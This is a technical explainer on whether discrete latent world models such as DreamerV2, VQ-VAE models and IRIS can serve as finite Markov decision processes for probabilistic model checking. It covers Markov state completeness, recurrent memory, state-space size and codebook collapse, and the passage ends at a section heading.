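# Discrete latent world models as finite state spaces for model checking

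## What a model checker needs and what a discrete world model offers

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what an agent will observe, and what reward it will receive, after each action. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and reward, build world models so that the agent can practise on predictions instead of in the real environment. Some world models describe each moment by a code, a fixed-length list of integers, each from a fixed range. Model checking, a technique from the field of formal verification, computes whether, or with what probability, a model satisfies a property stated in a formal logic, such as that a robot never hits a wall.

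Standard model checkers need a model with finitely many states. A discrete code can take only finitely many values, so a trained world model with discrete codes seems usable as direct input to a model checker. It is harder to establish what must be true for the number the checker computes to be meaningful, and the first step is to look at what the checker takes as input.

### Finite MDPs and the reachability query

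That input is a finite Markov decision process, or MDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, defines an MDP as a tuple $(S, s_0, Act, P, AP, L)$. $S$ is a finite set of states, $s_0$ is the initial state and $Act$ is a finite set of actions. For each state $s$ and each action $a$ available there, $P$ gives a probability distribution over next states. $AP$ is a finite set of atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "collision", and the labelling function $L$ assigns to every state the propositions that hold in it. "Markov" means that the next-state probabilities may depend only on the current state and action.

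An MDP does not specify which action the agent takes in each state. A policy that picks one action in every state turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which is an MDP with one choice per state. In a Markov chain, the event "the system eventually reaches an unsafe state" has a definite probability.

The most important query for safety is maximum reachability, which gives the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching a state labeled "unsafe". In Storm's notation, this is `Pmax=? [F "unsafe"]`, where F stands for "finally". A low maximum is a strong result because no policy in the model has a higher probability of reaching an unsafe state.

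Three states are enough to compute one by hand. A delivery cart is in a corridor (state $c$) and ends up either in a collision ($u$, with the label "unsafe") or at its goal ($g$). Both $u$ and $g$ are absorbing, so the cart stays there. In the corridor it has two actions:

| Action in $c$ | stays in $c$ | moves to $u$ | moves to $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| fast | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

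Let $x$ be the maximum probability of a collision from $c$. From $u$ the probability is 1 and from $g$ it is 0, so

$$x = \max(0.1 + 0.6x,\; 0.2).$$

If "slow" is the worse choice, then $x = 0.1 + 0.6x$ and $x = 0.25$. That exceeds 0.2, so the assumption holds and the answer is 0.25. The cart achieves the minimum, 0.2, by always going fast. Going slow carries half the risk per step but can leave the cart in the corridor to run the risk again, which is easy to miss when looking at single steps.

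A model checker solves a system of such equations, one per state. A common method starts every unknown at 0 and applies the right-hand side repeatedly; here $x$ takes the values 0, 0.2, 0.22, 0.232, 0.2392 and so on, converging to 0.25. The calculation also yields a policy that attains the maximum, and for this kind of query the policy needs no memory. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) points out that simulation would only estimate the probability from sampled paths, whereas Storm computes it on the whole chain up to a small numerical error. An example of ordinary size is the children's board game that Volk and colleagues use as their running example, in which players try to pick fruit before a raven arrives. The full game has 22,469 states, and the best possible play wins with probability 0.6314.

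### How a world model learns and what it is for

A programmer writes down every transition probability in the board game, but a world model has to learn them. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) presents DreamerV2, an agent whose world model learns from recorded sequences of images, actions and rewards. At each step, an encoder network turns the current image into a latent, an internal description much smaller than the image. A second network, the transition predictor, predicts the distribution of that latent without access to the image. Other networks use the model's state to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. Training reduces the errors in these reconstructions and predictions, along with the difference between the encoder's and the transition predictor's distributions.

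After that, images are no longer needed. The predictor samples a latent, the policy network picks an action, and the two repeat this for 15 steps. The policy learns from these imagined sequences, and a second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward will follow. In the Atari experiments, the policy learned from 468 billion imagined states, compared with 50 million inputs from the real games.

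The transition predictor is the relevant part for verification. It maps the current situation to probabilities for what comes next, as $P$ does in the tuple. Hafner and colleagues use the term "imagination MDP" for the process in which they train the policy.

### Two ways to make the latents discrete

Many earlier world models used vectors of real numbers as latents, and a checker that enumerates states cannot use a space of real vectors. There are two main ways to get a finite set instead.

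One is vector quantization, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* as the VQ-VAE. It is an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the input and a decoder rebuilds it, with a codebook between the two. The codebook is a list of $K$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$ that the model learns along with everything else. The lookup works as follows:

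1. The encoder maps the image $x$ to a real vector $z_e(x)$ of the same length as the codebook vectors.
2. The model finds the nearest codebook vector and keeps its index, $k = \arg\min_j \lVert z_e(x) - e_j \rVert_2$. This index is the token.
3. The decoder receives $e_k$ in place of $z_e(x)$ and reconstructs the image from it.

Suppose the codebook holds (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the encoder outputs (0.8, 0.3). The squared distances are 0.73, 0.13 and 1.13. The second is the smallest, so the token is 2 and the decoder receives (1, 0), which loses the difference between (0.8, 0.3) and (1, 0). In practice the encoder outputs a grid of vectors and the lookup runs at every position. For 84 by 84 pixel frames from the 3D game environment DeepMind Lab, van den Oord and colleagues used a grid of 21 by 21 tokens. *Smaller World Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Robine, Uelwer and Harmeling,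 2020) uses the same lookup in an Atari world model, with 6 by 6 tokens and a codebook of 128 entries.

Training runs into a difficulty at step 2. Neural networks learn by gradients, and a small change in $z_e(x)$ usually leaves the token as it was, so the lookup passes no useful gradient back to the encoder. The remedy is to skip the lookup on the way back and copy the gradient at the decoder's input unchanged to the encoder's output. The loss then has three parts:

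$$L = -\log p(x \mid e_k) + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)] - e_k \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert z_e(x) - \mathrm{sg}[e_k] \rVert_2^2$$

The operator sg, for "stop gradient", treats its argument as a constant. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second moves the chosen codebook vector towards the encoder's output. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the aim as making each codebook vector summarize a cluster of outputs. The third keeps the encoder's output close to the chosen vector. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and found that results differed little for values between 0.1 and 2.0.

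DreamerV2's encoder produces a code without using a codebook. It outputs 32 lists of 32 scores, converts each list into probabilities, and draws one class from each. The 32 drawn classes form the code, which can be written as a 1,024-bit vector with a 1 for each drawn class and a 0 for every other class.

Drawing a class blocks the gradient just as the lookup does, and the remedy is similar. The straight-through gradient uses the drawn sample on the way forward and the gradient of the probabilities on the way back. Hafner and colleagues implement it by replacing the sample with

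$$\text{sample} + \text{probs} - \mathrm{sg}[\text{probs}].$$

If the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the draw picks the second class, the expression equals (0, 1, 0) because the two copies of the probabilities cancel. But its derivative is the derivative of the probabilities, because the sample and the stopped copy are treated as constants. The resulting gradient is biased, but *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) calls the same trick effective in the VQ-VAE.

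The codebook lookup is deterministic, so a given input always yields the same tokens. DreamerV2's encoder samples its codes at random and takes the model's memory as input along with the image, so the same frame can receive different codes, a difference that matters for a checker.

### Why designers wanted discrete latents

Neither model was designed for verification. Van den Oord and colleagues wanted to avoid posterior collapse, in which a strong decoder learns to ignore the latents. They also thought that discrete symbols suited language and speech and would be a natural basis for planning. Robine and colleagues suppose, without testing this separately, that discreteness stabilizes the dynamics network because the network scores a fixed set of categories instead of predicting real values that shift during training.

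Hafner and colleagues compared categorical latents with Gaussian ones (continuous latents drawn from normal distributions) in DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games. The agent scored better with categorical latents on 42 games, worse on 8 and about the same on 5. They say they do not know why, but offer four hypotheses, all about prediction and learning. One is that a categorical predictor can represent several distinct outcomes at once, while a single Gaussian has to cover them with one broad peak. Another is that categories suit abrupt events, such as entering a new room or an enemy vanishing from the screen. The other two concern sparsity and better-behaved gradients.

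More recent work comes a little closer to formal methods. In *Discrete World Models via Regularization*, Bizzaro and Serafini (2026) learn Boolean latents because these are convenient for search heuristics and symbolic planning. Their training loss encourages the bits to be informative and independent of one another, and encourages each action to change only a few of them.

The codes can still be used for model checking. However, a maximum over all policies depends on every state that some policy can reach, whereas a single policy can benefit from a model that is right most of the time along the routes that policy takes. If the model is wrong about states that were rarely visited in training, the maximizing policy may lead straight to them.

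### The shortcut and its five conditions

Model checking a learned controller usually involves a separate abstraction step. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021), for instance, first divides the continuous state space into a finite set of abstract states, then trains the network on those. The same abstraction gives a finite transition system to verify. The method worked on four classical control problems, but someone has to choose how finely to divide the state space, and that choice trades the controller's performance against the size of the model.

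A discrete world model seems to make that step unnecessary. It has a finite set of codes and a network that outputs probabilities over them, both learned from raw images. This is attractive because, as Delgrange (2026) notes in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, the need for explicit, finite models is one of the main obstacles to using formal synthesis (the automatic construction of policies that provably meet a specification) in open-ended domains.

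Verification researchers have mostly avoided using an existing world model's latents directly as the state space. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) train a discrete latent MDP specifically to work with existing model checkers. In the work-in-progress paper *Neuro-Symbolic Planning under Uncertainty in Unknown Models*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) consider using Dreamer's latents unchanged but reject them, because there are far too many possible codes and the model's memory makes the states and transitions hard to extract. Their prototype shrinks the latent space, to 256 states in a first test with images of digits, and their full design replaces the continuous memory with a discrete one.

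Their two objections concern some of the five conditions that must hold for a checker's answer on a discrete world model to be useful.

1. **The code is the whole state.** The probabilities of the next code may depend only on the current code and the action. In Dreamer models they also depend on a recurrent state, a continuous memory vector, and in transformer world models on a context window of earlier steps. The imagination MDP of DreamerV2 is Markovian only because its state includes the memory vector as well as the code. Storm's users face the same rule when they write models by hand: Volk and colleagues warn that two state objects that compare as equal must represent the same logical state.

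2. **Codes keep apart what the property must keep apart.** If one code covers both a frame with a collision and a frame without, every labelling of that code is wrong for one of them. Delgrange and colleagues make this an explicit assumption: an environment state and its latent state must carry the same labels. The futures have to agree too. The exact standard is bisimulation, under which two states count as equivalent if they have the same labels and, for every action, the same probability of moving into each class of equivalent states. Reconstruction training aims at something else. DreamerV2 did badly at Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that the ball, which fills a single pixel, contributes too little to the image error for the latents to represent it well. A property about the ball would then be hopeless.

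3. **Each code can be labelled.** In the fruit game the state records how much fruit is left and where the raven stands, so a few lines of program decide whether the players have won. A code is a row of integers without names. Someone has to work out which rows mean "collision", and that includes rows that no recorded frame ever produced.

4. **The transitions can be written down and stored.** Finite is a weak word here. DreamerV2 has $32^{32}$ possible codes, about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$, and the 6 by 6 grid of Robine and colleagues allows $128^{36}$, about $7 \times 10^{75}$. Most of these may never occur, but a model's own predictions do not necessarily rule them out. In DreamerV3, the successor that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, every predicted distribution is a mixture of 99% network output and 1% uniform noise. No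 class ever gets probability zero, so at each step every code is a possible successor.

5. **The result says something about the real environment.** A checker's number is correct for the model it received, and small errors in that model can move it a long way. Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die in the fruit game vary by 1/36 around 1/6. The best winning probability, 0.6314 with a fair die, then lies anywhere from 0.4315 to 0.7961. A learned predictor has errors of its own, usually of unknown size. Delgrange and colleagues derive bounds on the gap between a latent model and its environment from errors that one can estimate by sampling. The main one is the average distance between the latent model's next-state distribution and the distribution of codes that the real environment produces. The average runs over the states that one particular policy visits, so a small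 value supports claims about that policy and much weaker ones about a maximum over all policies.

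## Which variables make up the state

The first of the five conditions is that the code is the whole state. Whether a model meets it depends on the architecture, so one can check it from the model's equations before running anything.

The state is everything that must be saved to pause an imagined sequence and resume it later without changing its probabilities. The network's weights are not part of it because they stay fixed, and neither are fresh random numbers. Any other value that one step writes and a later step reads is part of the state. In the Atari model of Robine and colleagues, for instance, simulated episodes end after a fixed number of steps, such as 50, because the model does not predict when a game is over. A finite MDP that reproduces those endings needs a step counter, which multiplies the number of states by up to 50.

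### Models in which the code is the whole state

For some models the file would hold a single code. Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained such models on small grid worlds in which an agent walks to a green square, through a gap in a wall in one world and through a door that needs a key in another. They first trained a VQ-VAE on frames from a million random-walk transitions and froze it. Then they trained a feed-forward network to predict the next code from the current code and an action. The network has no memory, so condition 1 holds by construction.

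Two of the environments are random because they replace the agent's action with another 10% of the time. To reproduce this, the model draws one of 32 outcomes from a learned distribution that depends on the code and the action. Given the outcome, the network scores the possible values of each token and selects the one with the highest score. Each pair of code and action therefore has at most 32 successors, which makes the transitions much easier to write down.

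In the environment with the wall, a code consists of 9 tokens from a codebook of 1,024, or 90 bits. That allows $2^{90}$ codes, about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$, for an environment with 172 distinct states. The encoder is deterministic, so if every state has one image, real frames produce at most 172 codes. The predictor can produce any other code only by getting a token wrong. A perfect predictor would give a graph that stops growing at 172 nodes, while one that sometimes errs leads the checker to codes that no frame produced. Training offers some protection against this, because Meyer and colleagues feed the network its own predictions for four steps in a row and correct it at each step.

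The lack of memory did no visible harm in these worlds. Meyer and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of 30 steps in each model and in the real environment and compared how often each state occurred. Small networks predicted rare events, such as picking up the key, better from discrete codes than from continuous latents, but the difference disappeared with large enough networks. Predictions were also far better when the network received each token as a one-hot vector (all zeros except for a single 1) than as its codebook vector, although both represent the same state for the model checker.

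*Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei et al., 2025) applies the same memoryless scheme to simulated robots. Its model predicts $p(c' \mid c, a)$, the distribution of the next code $c'$ given the current code $c$ and the action $a$. Each code has 512 entries with 15 possible values each, produced by finite scalar quantization, which rounds the encoder's outputs to a fixed grid. This gives $15^{512}$ possible codes, about $1.4 \times 10^{602}$. The design relies on an assumption in the paper's problem statement that the current observation and action determine the distribution of the next observation. That is plausible for these inputs, which are vectors of measurements (223 numbers for a simulated dog) rather than single images.

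Even so, this model is not yet a finite MDP. The dog's action is a vector of 38 real numbers, so the set of actions is infinite and someone has to choose a finite subset. The agent also plans with the expected next code, the average of all codes weighted by their probabilities, instead of sampling one. Suppose an entry can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model predicts −1 and 1 with probability one half each. The expected value is 0, which has zero probability under the model, and other probabilities can produce an average that is not a permitted value. Scannell and colleagues report that this works well for planning, probably because their codes are ordered and averages interpolate sensibly. An MDP, however, needs the distribution $p$ for its transitions.

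### Dreamer's recurrent state-space model

DreamerV2's world model does have a memory. Its architecture is the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, which Hafner and colleagues write as follows, with $x_t$ for the image, $a_t$ for the action, $h_t$ for the recurrent state and $z_t$ for the code:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_t &= f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) && \text{recurrent model}\\
z_t &\sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) && \text{encoder}\\
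\hat z_t &\sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) && \text{transition predictor}\\
\hat x_t,\ \hat r_t,\ \hat\gamma_t &\sim p(\,\cdot \mid h_t, z_t) && \text{image, reward and discount predictors}
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line stands for three separate networks. The discount predictor estimates whether the episode continues. During imagination there is no image, so the predicted code $\hat z_t$ replaces $z_t$ everywhere.

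The function $f$ is a gated recurrent unit, a standard network for processing sequences, and in the Atari experiments $h_t$ consists of 600 real numbers. No randomness enters $f$. One imagined step from the pair $(h, z)$ under action $a$ computes $h' = f(h, z, a)$ and then draws $z'$, which gives the transition probability

$$
P\big((h', z') \mid (h, z), a\big) =
\begin{cases}
p(z' \mid h') & \text{if } h' = f(h, z, a),\\
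0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The pair $(h, z)$ is a Markov state because the right-hand side contains only $h$, $z$ and $a$. The code $z$, which is the only discrete part of the pair, is not a Markov state on its own, because $p(z' \mid h')$ changes when $h$ changes.

The DreamerV2 paper gives the transition predictor of its imagination MDP as $p(\hat z_t \mid \hat z_{t-1}, \hat a_{t-1})$, where $\hat z$ stands for the recurrent state and the code joined. A reader who takes $\hat z$ for the 32 categorical variables alone will mistake the code for a Markov state.

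Training gives a reason to doubt that the code holds nearly everything and that $h$ is only a minor correction. Hafner and colleagues explain that the penalty on differences between the encoder's and the transition predictor's distributions limits how much information the code takes from the image and encourages the model to reuse what it already has from past steps. The image predictor receives $h$ as well as $z$, so $h$ can store information about a wall that has been in view for a minute without adding to the penalty, while the code carries only what is new. The code may then lack facts that are plainly visible in the current frame. The reward and discount predictors also receive $h$, so whether a moment counts as a crash can depend on the continuous part of the state.

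### Why the pair unrolls into a tree

The graph can be finite only if paths lead back to states already reached. In the cart example, the action "slow" could leave the cart in the corridor, which was the same state as before, so a single equation covered every later attempt. With a continuous memory $h$, the cart is in the corridor again but $h$ has changed, so the checker has to treat this as a new state.

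A model with one memory number and a code of one bit shows how this happens. Let

$$h_t = \tfrac{1}{2} h_{t-1} + z_{t-1}, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

After two steps, the code sequences 00, 10, 01 and 11 give $h = 0$, $0.5$, $1$ and $1.5$. Each history gives a different value, so there are $2^n$ values after $n$ steps. If the memory kept only the last code, $h_t = z_{t-1}$, there would be only two values, and the graph would stop growing after one step.

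Dreamer's memory $h$ has 600 coordinates, and two histories lead to the same state only if all of them agree exactly. Training does not require this, so different histories generally give different $h$, and exploration from a starting state produces a tree in which every node is a new state. With only two actions and three likely codes after each, the tree has $6^{15}$ nodes at depth 15, about $4.7 \times 10^{11}$, even if a few dozen states would be enough to describe the environment.

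A computer stores $h$ with finite precision, so the number of states is finite. At 32 bits per number, 600 numbers take 19,200 bits, which allows up to $2^{19200}$ memory vectors, or about $10^{5780}$. The tree must eventually reach a repeated state, but finiteness guarantees this only after the tree has used up all the combinations. Repeats would also be unreliable, because graphics processors may add numbers in different orders and round the last digit differently, so two states can be equal on one machine and different on another.

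In recurrent networks, the influence of old inputs fades, which may allow a finite approximation of the state. In the small example, a code's influence halves at every step. Two histories that share their last $k$ codes differ in $h$ by at most $2^{1-k}$, which is less than two millionths for $k = 20$. Merging such histories gives about a million states ($2^{20}$) instead of infinitely many. But the merged states are only nearly equal, so the checker's answer carries an error that still needs a bound.

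### Token transformers and the context window

IRIS, the world model that Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret presented in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2023), has no vector like $h$. It encodes each frame as 16 tokens from a codebook of 512, and a transformer predicts the next frame's tokens from the tokens and actions in its context window. The file in the save-and-resume test must therefore hold the whole window. For a window of $L$ frames, the state is

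$$w_t = (z_{t-L+1}, a_{t-L+1}, \dots, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, z_t).$$

A step appends the new action and the new frame and deletes the oldest frame with its action. The probability of the new frame depends only on $w_t$ and $a_t$, so the windows form an MDP with finitely many states, provided that the actions are finite in number. The same reasoning applies to every transformer with a fixed window. (Windows at the start of an episode are shorter and add some states.)

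Because $512 = 2^9$, one frame has $2^{9 \times 16} = 2^{144}$ possible codes, about $2.2 \times 10^{43}$. A window of 20 frames has $2^{144 \times 20} = 2^{2880}$, about $10^{867}$, not counting the actions.

Unlike a recurrent state, a window of the last $L$ steps gives a graph that closes without any rounding, because two histories that agree over those steps lead to exactly the same state. But the graph can be very large, however small the environment is. With two actions and three possible codes after each, there are $6^{19}$ different windows of 20 frames that begin with one given frame, or about $6 \times 10^{14}$. Most of these windows are probably equivalent, since the last few frames usually determine what happens next. But a trained transformer rarely gives old frames a weight of exactly zero, so the predicted probabilities differ slightly from window to window and the checker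 can't merge the windows exactly.

Some newer models replace the transformer with a different sequence network, and there it takes more care to find the state. Wang, Dusparic and colleagues (2024), in *Drama*, use Mamba-2, a network that processes long sequences at a cost that grows only linearly with their length. Their equations give a "deterministic state variable" $d_t$ as a function of a window of past codes and actions, and the next code's distribution depends on $d_t$ alone. This makes $d_t$ look like Dreamer's $h_t$. But Wang and colleagues point out that $d_t$ is distinct from the hidden states with which such networks track a sequence. In its basic form, a network of this kind computes

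$$H_t = A H_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C^{\top} H_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the input, here a code and an action. The output $y_t$ is a projection of the hidden state $H_t$, so two different hidden states can give the same output now and different ones later. A file that held only the output could not resume the sequence. The state has to include $H_t$, which is again a set of real numbers. The one-number memory in the tree example is this recurrence with $A = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $B = C = 1$, apart from a shift of one step in time.

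### What a single frame leaves out

The model of Robine and colleagues has a recurrent memory, though its design partly reduces the need for one. A convolutional LSTM, which is a recurrent network, holds this memory in a grid matching the 6 by 6 tokens. It updates the memory from the current code, the action and the previous memory, and then predicts the next code. The state before each action is therefore the current code and the memory left by the previous step.

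Frame stacking partly solves this problem by giving the encoder the last four frames at once, so that a code can contain how fast objects are moving. Robine and colleagues also trained a version whose encoder receives only one frame. In Pong, the agent's mean score over five training runs was 11.8 with four frames and −3.9 with one (the standard deviations were 6.9 and 7.6). The policy in these experiments receives only the code, not the LSTM's memory, so with one frame it has to act on the ball's position without information about its direction. The LSTM could still work out the direction from earlier codes, so the score probably dropped because the code lacks this information.

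Leaving velocity out of the state can make a model checker's result wrong, not just less precise. Take a ball on a line with positions 0 to 4, where reaching 0 means that the agent has missed it and reaching 4 means that it has gone to the other side. Half of the balls enter at position 3 and move left one position per step, and half enter at position 1 and move right. Each ball's outcome is certain from the start, because the agent misses all the balls that move left and none that move right.

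Now suppose the code records only the position. At positions 1, 2 and 3, half of the recorded balls move left and half move right, so a model that fits the data perfectly predicts each direction with probability one half. Let $x_i$ be the probability of a miss from position $i$:

$$x_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_3, \qquad x_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_2.$$

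The solution is $x_1 = \tfrac{3}{4}$, $x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $x_3 = \tfrac{1}{4}$. But half of all balls at position 3 end in a miss, so $x_3$ is wrong even as an average over the balls that pass through. In the model, straight flight becomes a random walk in which balls reverse in mid-air. The model's one-step predictions match the recorded frequencies, so a test of one-step accuracy would not reveal the error. Codes that record the last two positions remove it.

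### The counts side by side

Except for the 15 values used by Scannell and colleagues, every codebook size and number of classes in these models is a power of two, so the number of possible states can be found by adding bits. DreamerV2 has 32 variables of 5 bits each, or 160 bits in total, which gives $32^{32} = (2^5)^{32} = 2^{160}$ possible states.

| Model | Code | Number of codes | What else the next step needs |
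|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues, grid world with wall | 9 tokens from 1,024 | $2^{90} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{27}$ | nothing |
| Scannell and colleagues | 512 entries with 15 values | $15^{512} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{602}$ | nothing |
| DreamerV2 | 32 variables with 32 classes | $2^{160} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{48}$ | recurrent state of 600 real numbers |
| IRIS | 16 tokens from 512 | $2^{144} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{43}$ | earlier frames and actions in the window |
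| Robine and colleagues | 36 tokens from 128 | $2^{252} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{75}$ | memory of the convolutional LSTM |

The model with the most possible states is one whose code is a complete state. A large number of states is hard to store, but a checker that builds only reachable states may never need to build most of them. An incomplete state is a worse problem, because it makes the finite MDP wrong regardless of its size.

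These architectures are still in use. The robot model of Scannell and colleagues is one example. Another is *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025), which builds on DreamerV3 for simulated driving and robot navigation. It gives the model's state as the pair $(z_t, h_t)$, with the same recurrence as in DreamerV2. The Boolean latents of Bizzaro and Serafini (2026) are also discrete. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses continuous latents instead, so it has no finite set of codes.

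### Removing the memory

Anyone who has a trained DreamerV2 or V3 and wants a finite MDP will be tempted to ignore $h$. One can collect many recorded moments, count which codes follow each pair of code and action, and use the frequencies as transition probabilities. If the model's predictions stand in for the recorded successors, this amounts to

$$\bar P(z' \mid z, a) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim w(\cdot \mid z, a)}\big[\,p(z' \mid f(h, z, a))\,\big],$$

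where $w(\cdot \mid z, a)$ is the distribution of memory vectors that occurred in the recordings together with code $z$ and action $a$. The ball on the line shows what such averaging can do. There is a further problem for maximum reachability. The weights $w$ depend on the policy that made the recordings, because another policy arrives at the same code through other histories. A maximum over all policies would then use averages that are right for one policy at most.

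One can measure how much the memory matters before giving it up. For recorded moments, one replaces $h$ with $h_0$, the memory at the start of an episode, keeps the code and the action, and compares the predicted distributions of the next code before and after the replacement. Zollicoffer and colleagues do something related with DreamerV3's image predictor. They reconstruct an image from its code with the memory reset and reject the image as corrupted if the error exceeds a threshold. They use this to detect faulty sensors, so their results do not show how complete the codes are. In a test of completeness, a small difference would be reassuring, but a large one would be harder to interpret because it may only reflect an unusual combination of code and memory.

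It is cleaner to train a model without memory from the start, as Meyer and colleagues and Scannell and colleagues did. The model loses nothing if each observation contains everything relevant to the future, as a view of the whole grid or a full set of robot measurements can. Otherwise, retraining cannot help, because a memoryless network fitted to single frames of the ball learns the same random walk.

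Stacking frames supplies some of the missing history while leaving the dynamics memoryless. Two frames are enough to estimate a velocity and three an acceleration, but a short stack can't show that the agent picked up a key a minute ago unless the key is still on the screen. Robine and colleagues also note a drawback, which is that the same frame can receive different codes depending on the three frames before it, making the next code harder to predict. Their scores suggest that this matters in practice. The version with one frame had the higher mean in 20 of the 36 games they tested, including Gopher, where it scored 1,398 against 687, although many of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. Stacking alone would not make their model a finite MDP, since they kept the LSTM in both versions.

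Two successive stacks of four frames share three frames, but the architecture doesn't force a predicted code to encode the same content for those frames as the code before it. A model checker would follow a transition between inconsistent codes like any other, even though it is impossible.

When the relevant history is long, the memory can also be made discrete. If there are $N$ codes and the memory takes one of $M$ values, each state is a pair of a code and a memory value, so there are $N \times M$ states. For example, 256 codes and 16 memory values would give 4,096 states, few enough to enumerate. The Gumbel state space model that Hudák and colleagues are designing has such a memory, but they left the memory out of their tests with images of digits and have so far limited the prototype to fully observable environments. Those tests therefore don't show how large $M$ would have to be.

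One could instead cluster the memory vectors of an already trained model and treat each cluster as one value. This avoids retraining, but two vectors in the same cluster can lead to different clusters at the next step, so the transition probabilities between clusters are again averages that depend on how the data was collected. In the example with $h_t = \tfrac{1}{2}h_{t-1} + z_{t-1}$, old differences halve at each step, so the clustering error stays bounded. But a memory that has to hold a fact for a long time, such as whether the door is locked, must preserve the difference between locked and unlocked, and the clusters have to keep the two cases separate.

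The last remedy leaves the model unchanged and checks a bounded property, such as "reaches an unsafe state within $T$ steps". The tree is then finite, with depth $T$, and its states are exactly the model's own. The number of nodes grows exponentially with depth. With two actions and three codes after each, there are $6^5 = 7{,}776$ nodes at depth 5 and the $4.7 \times 10^{11}$ mentioned earlier at depth 15. Three codes per action is also a low estimate for Dreamer. If only ten of the 32 variables have two likely classes each, every action has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ likely successors.

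A bounded question suits the way these models learn. DreamerV2's policy learns from imagined sequences that last one second, because each of their 15 steps covers four frames of an Atari game that runs at 60 frames per second. Predictions much further ahead play no direct part in that training. But we can infer little about a whole game from a result that covers only one second. Suppose that at each step a system stays where it is with probability 0.999, crashes with probability 0.00025 and otherwise reaches its goal. The probability that it ever crashes is $0.00025 / 0.001 = 0.25$. The probability that it crashes within 15 steps is $0.25 \times (1 - 0.999^{15})$, or about 0.004. A tree of depth 15 gives only the second probability.

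## Codebook collapse and unused codes

A code can be the complete state of its model and still describe the environment badly. The second of the five conditions requires codes to distinguish whatever the property distinguishes. A model with a codebook can lose these distinctions through codebook collapse, in which training leaves most entries unused. *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a standard vector-quantized image model with 65,536 entries, trained on ImageNet photos, used 1.4% of its entries, or about 920, to encode the validation images.

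### How entries drop out of use

The VQ-VAE loss moves only the codebook vector that the lookup selects. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, follow what happens to the others when each training step uses a single image:

1. The encoder maps image A to a vector, the lookup selects the nearest entry, and that entry moves towards the vector.
2. The same step changes the encoder's weights. All images share these weights, so the outputs for other images shift too.
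3. The output for image B may now lie closer to a different entry, because B's old entry stayed where it was.
4. If no other image selects B's old entry, it receives no more gradient. The encoder keeps changing, and the entry falls further behind.

For example, a codebook on a line might have entries at 1 and 3, with the boundary between them at 2. If the encoder maps input A to 1.0 and input B to 2.8, they get different tokens. A training step on A alone moves neither entry, because A's output already equals its entry, but it can shift the encoder's outputs. If it shifts them all down by 0.9, B moves to 1.9, which is 0.9 from the first entry and 1.1 from the second, so A and B now share a token. From then on, the commitment term, which is the third term of the loss, pulls both outputs towards 1, and the entry at 3 gets no gradient.

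Zhu and colleagues emphasize that outputs and the entries selected for them are pulled toward each other. In a toy example with ten vectors and two targets, the vector nearest each target moved and the other eight did not.

The process can feed itself. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *NSVQ*, write the quantization error as $\epsilon = z_q - z_e$, the selected vector minus the encoder's output. The encoder receives a gradient that the decoder computed at $z_q$, although its output was $z_e$. To first order, the resulting error in the encoder's gradient is

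$$J^{\top} H \epsilon,$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the encoder's output with respect to its weights and $H$ the second derivatives of the decoder's loss. With fewer entries in use, $\epsilon$ tends to grow, the gradient becomes less accurate, and the encoder may drift more.

Researchers disagree about how much the codebook's starting position matters. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) reports synthetic experiments in which training avoided collapse only if the initial entries were distributed roughly like the encoder's outputs. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) emphasizes that the lookup doesn't guarantee that every entry is matched to an output. Lu, Guo and colleagues found that a good start was not enough. They first trained an autoencoder without quantization and placed the entries with k-means, an algorithm that puts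 each entry at the mean of a cluster of outputs. Usage still fell once they trained with quantization, while the encoder kept moving. They also varied the encoder's learning rate from a tenth of its normal value to ten times that value and found that, without countermeasures, higher rates made the encoder drift more and left more entries unused.

Larger batches should help because each step updates more codebook entries. Lu, Koyun and colleagues found better reconstructions with larger batches, which fits this explanation, but the evidence is indirect because they plotted image quality, not codebook usage.

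### Posterior collapse in categorical latents

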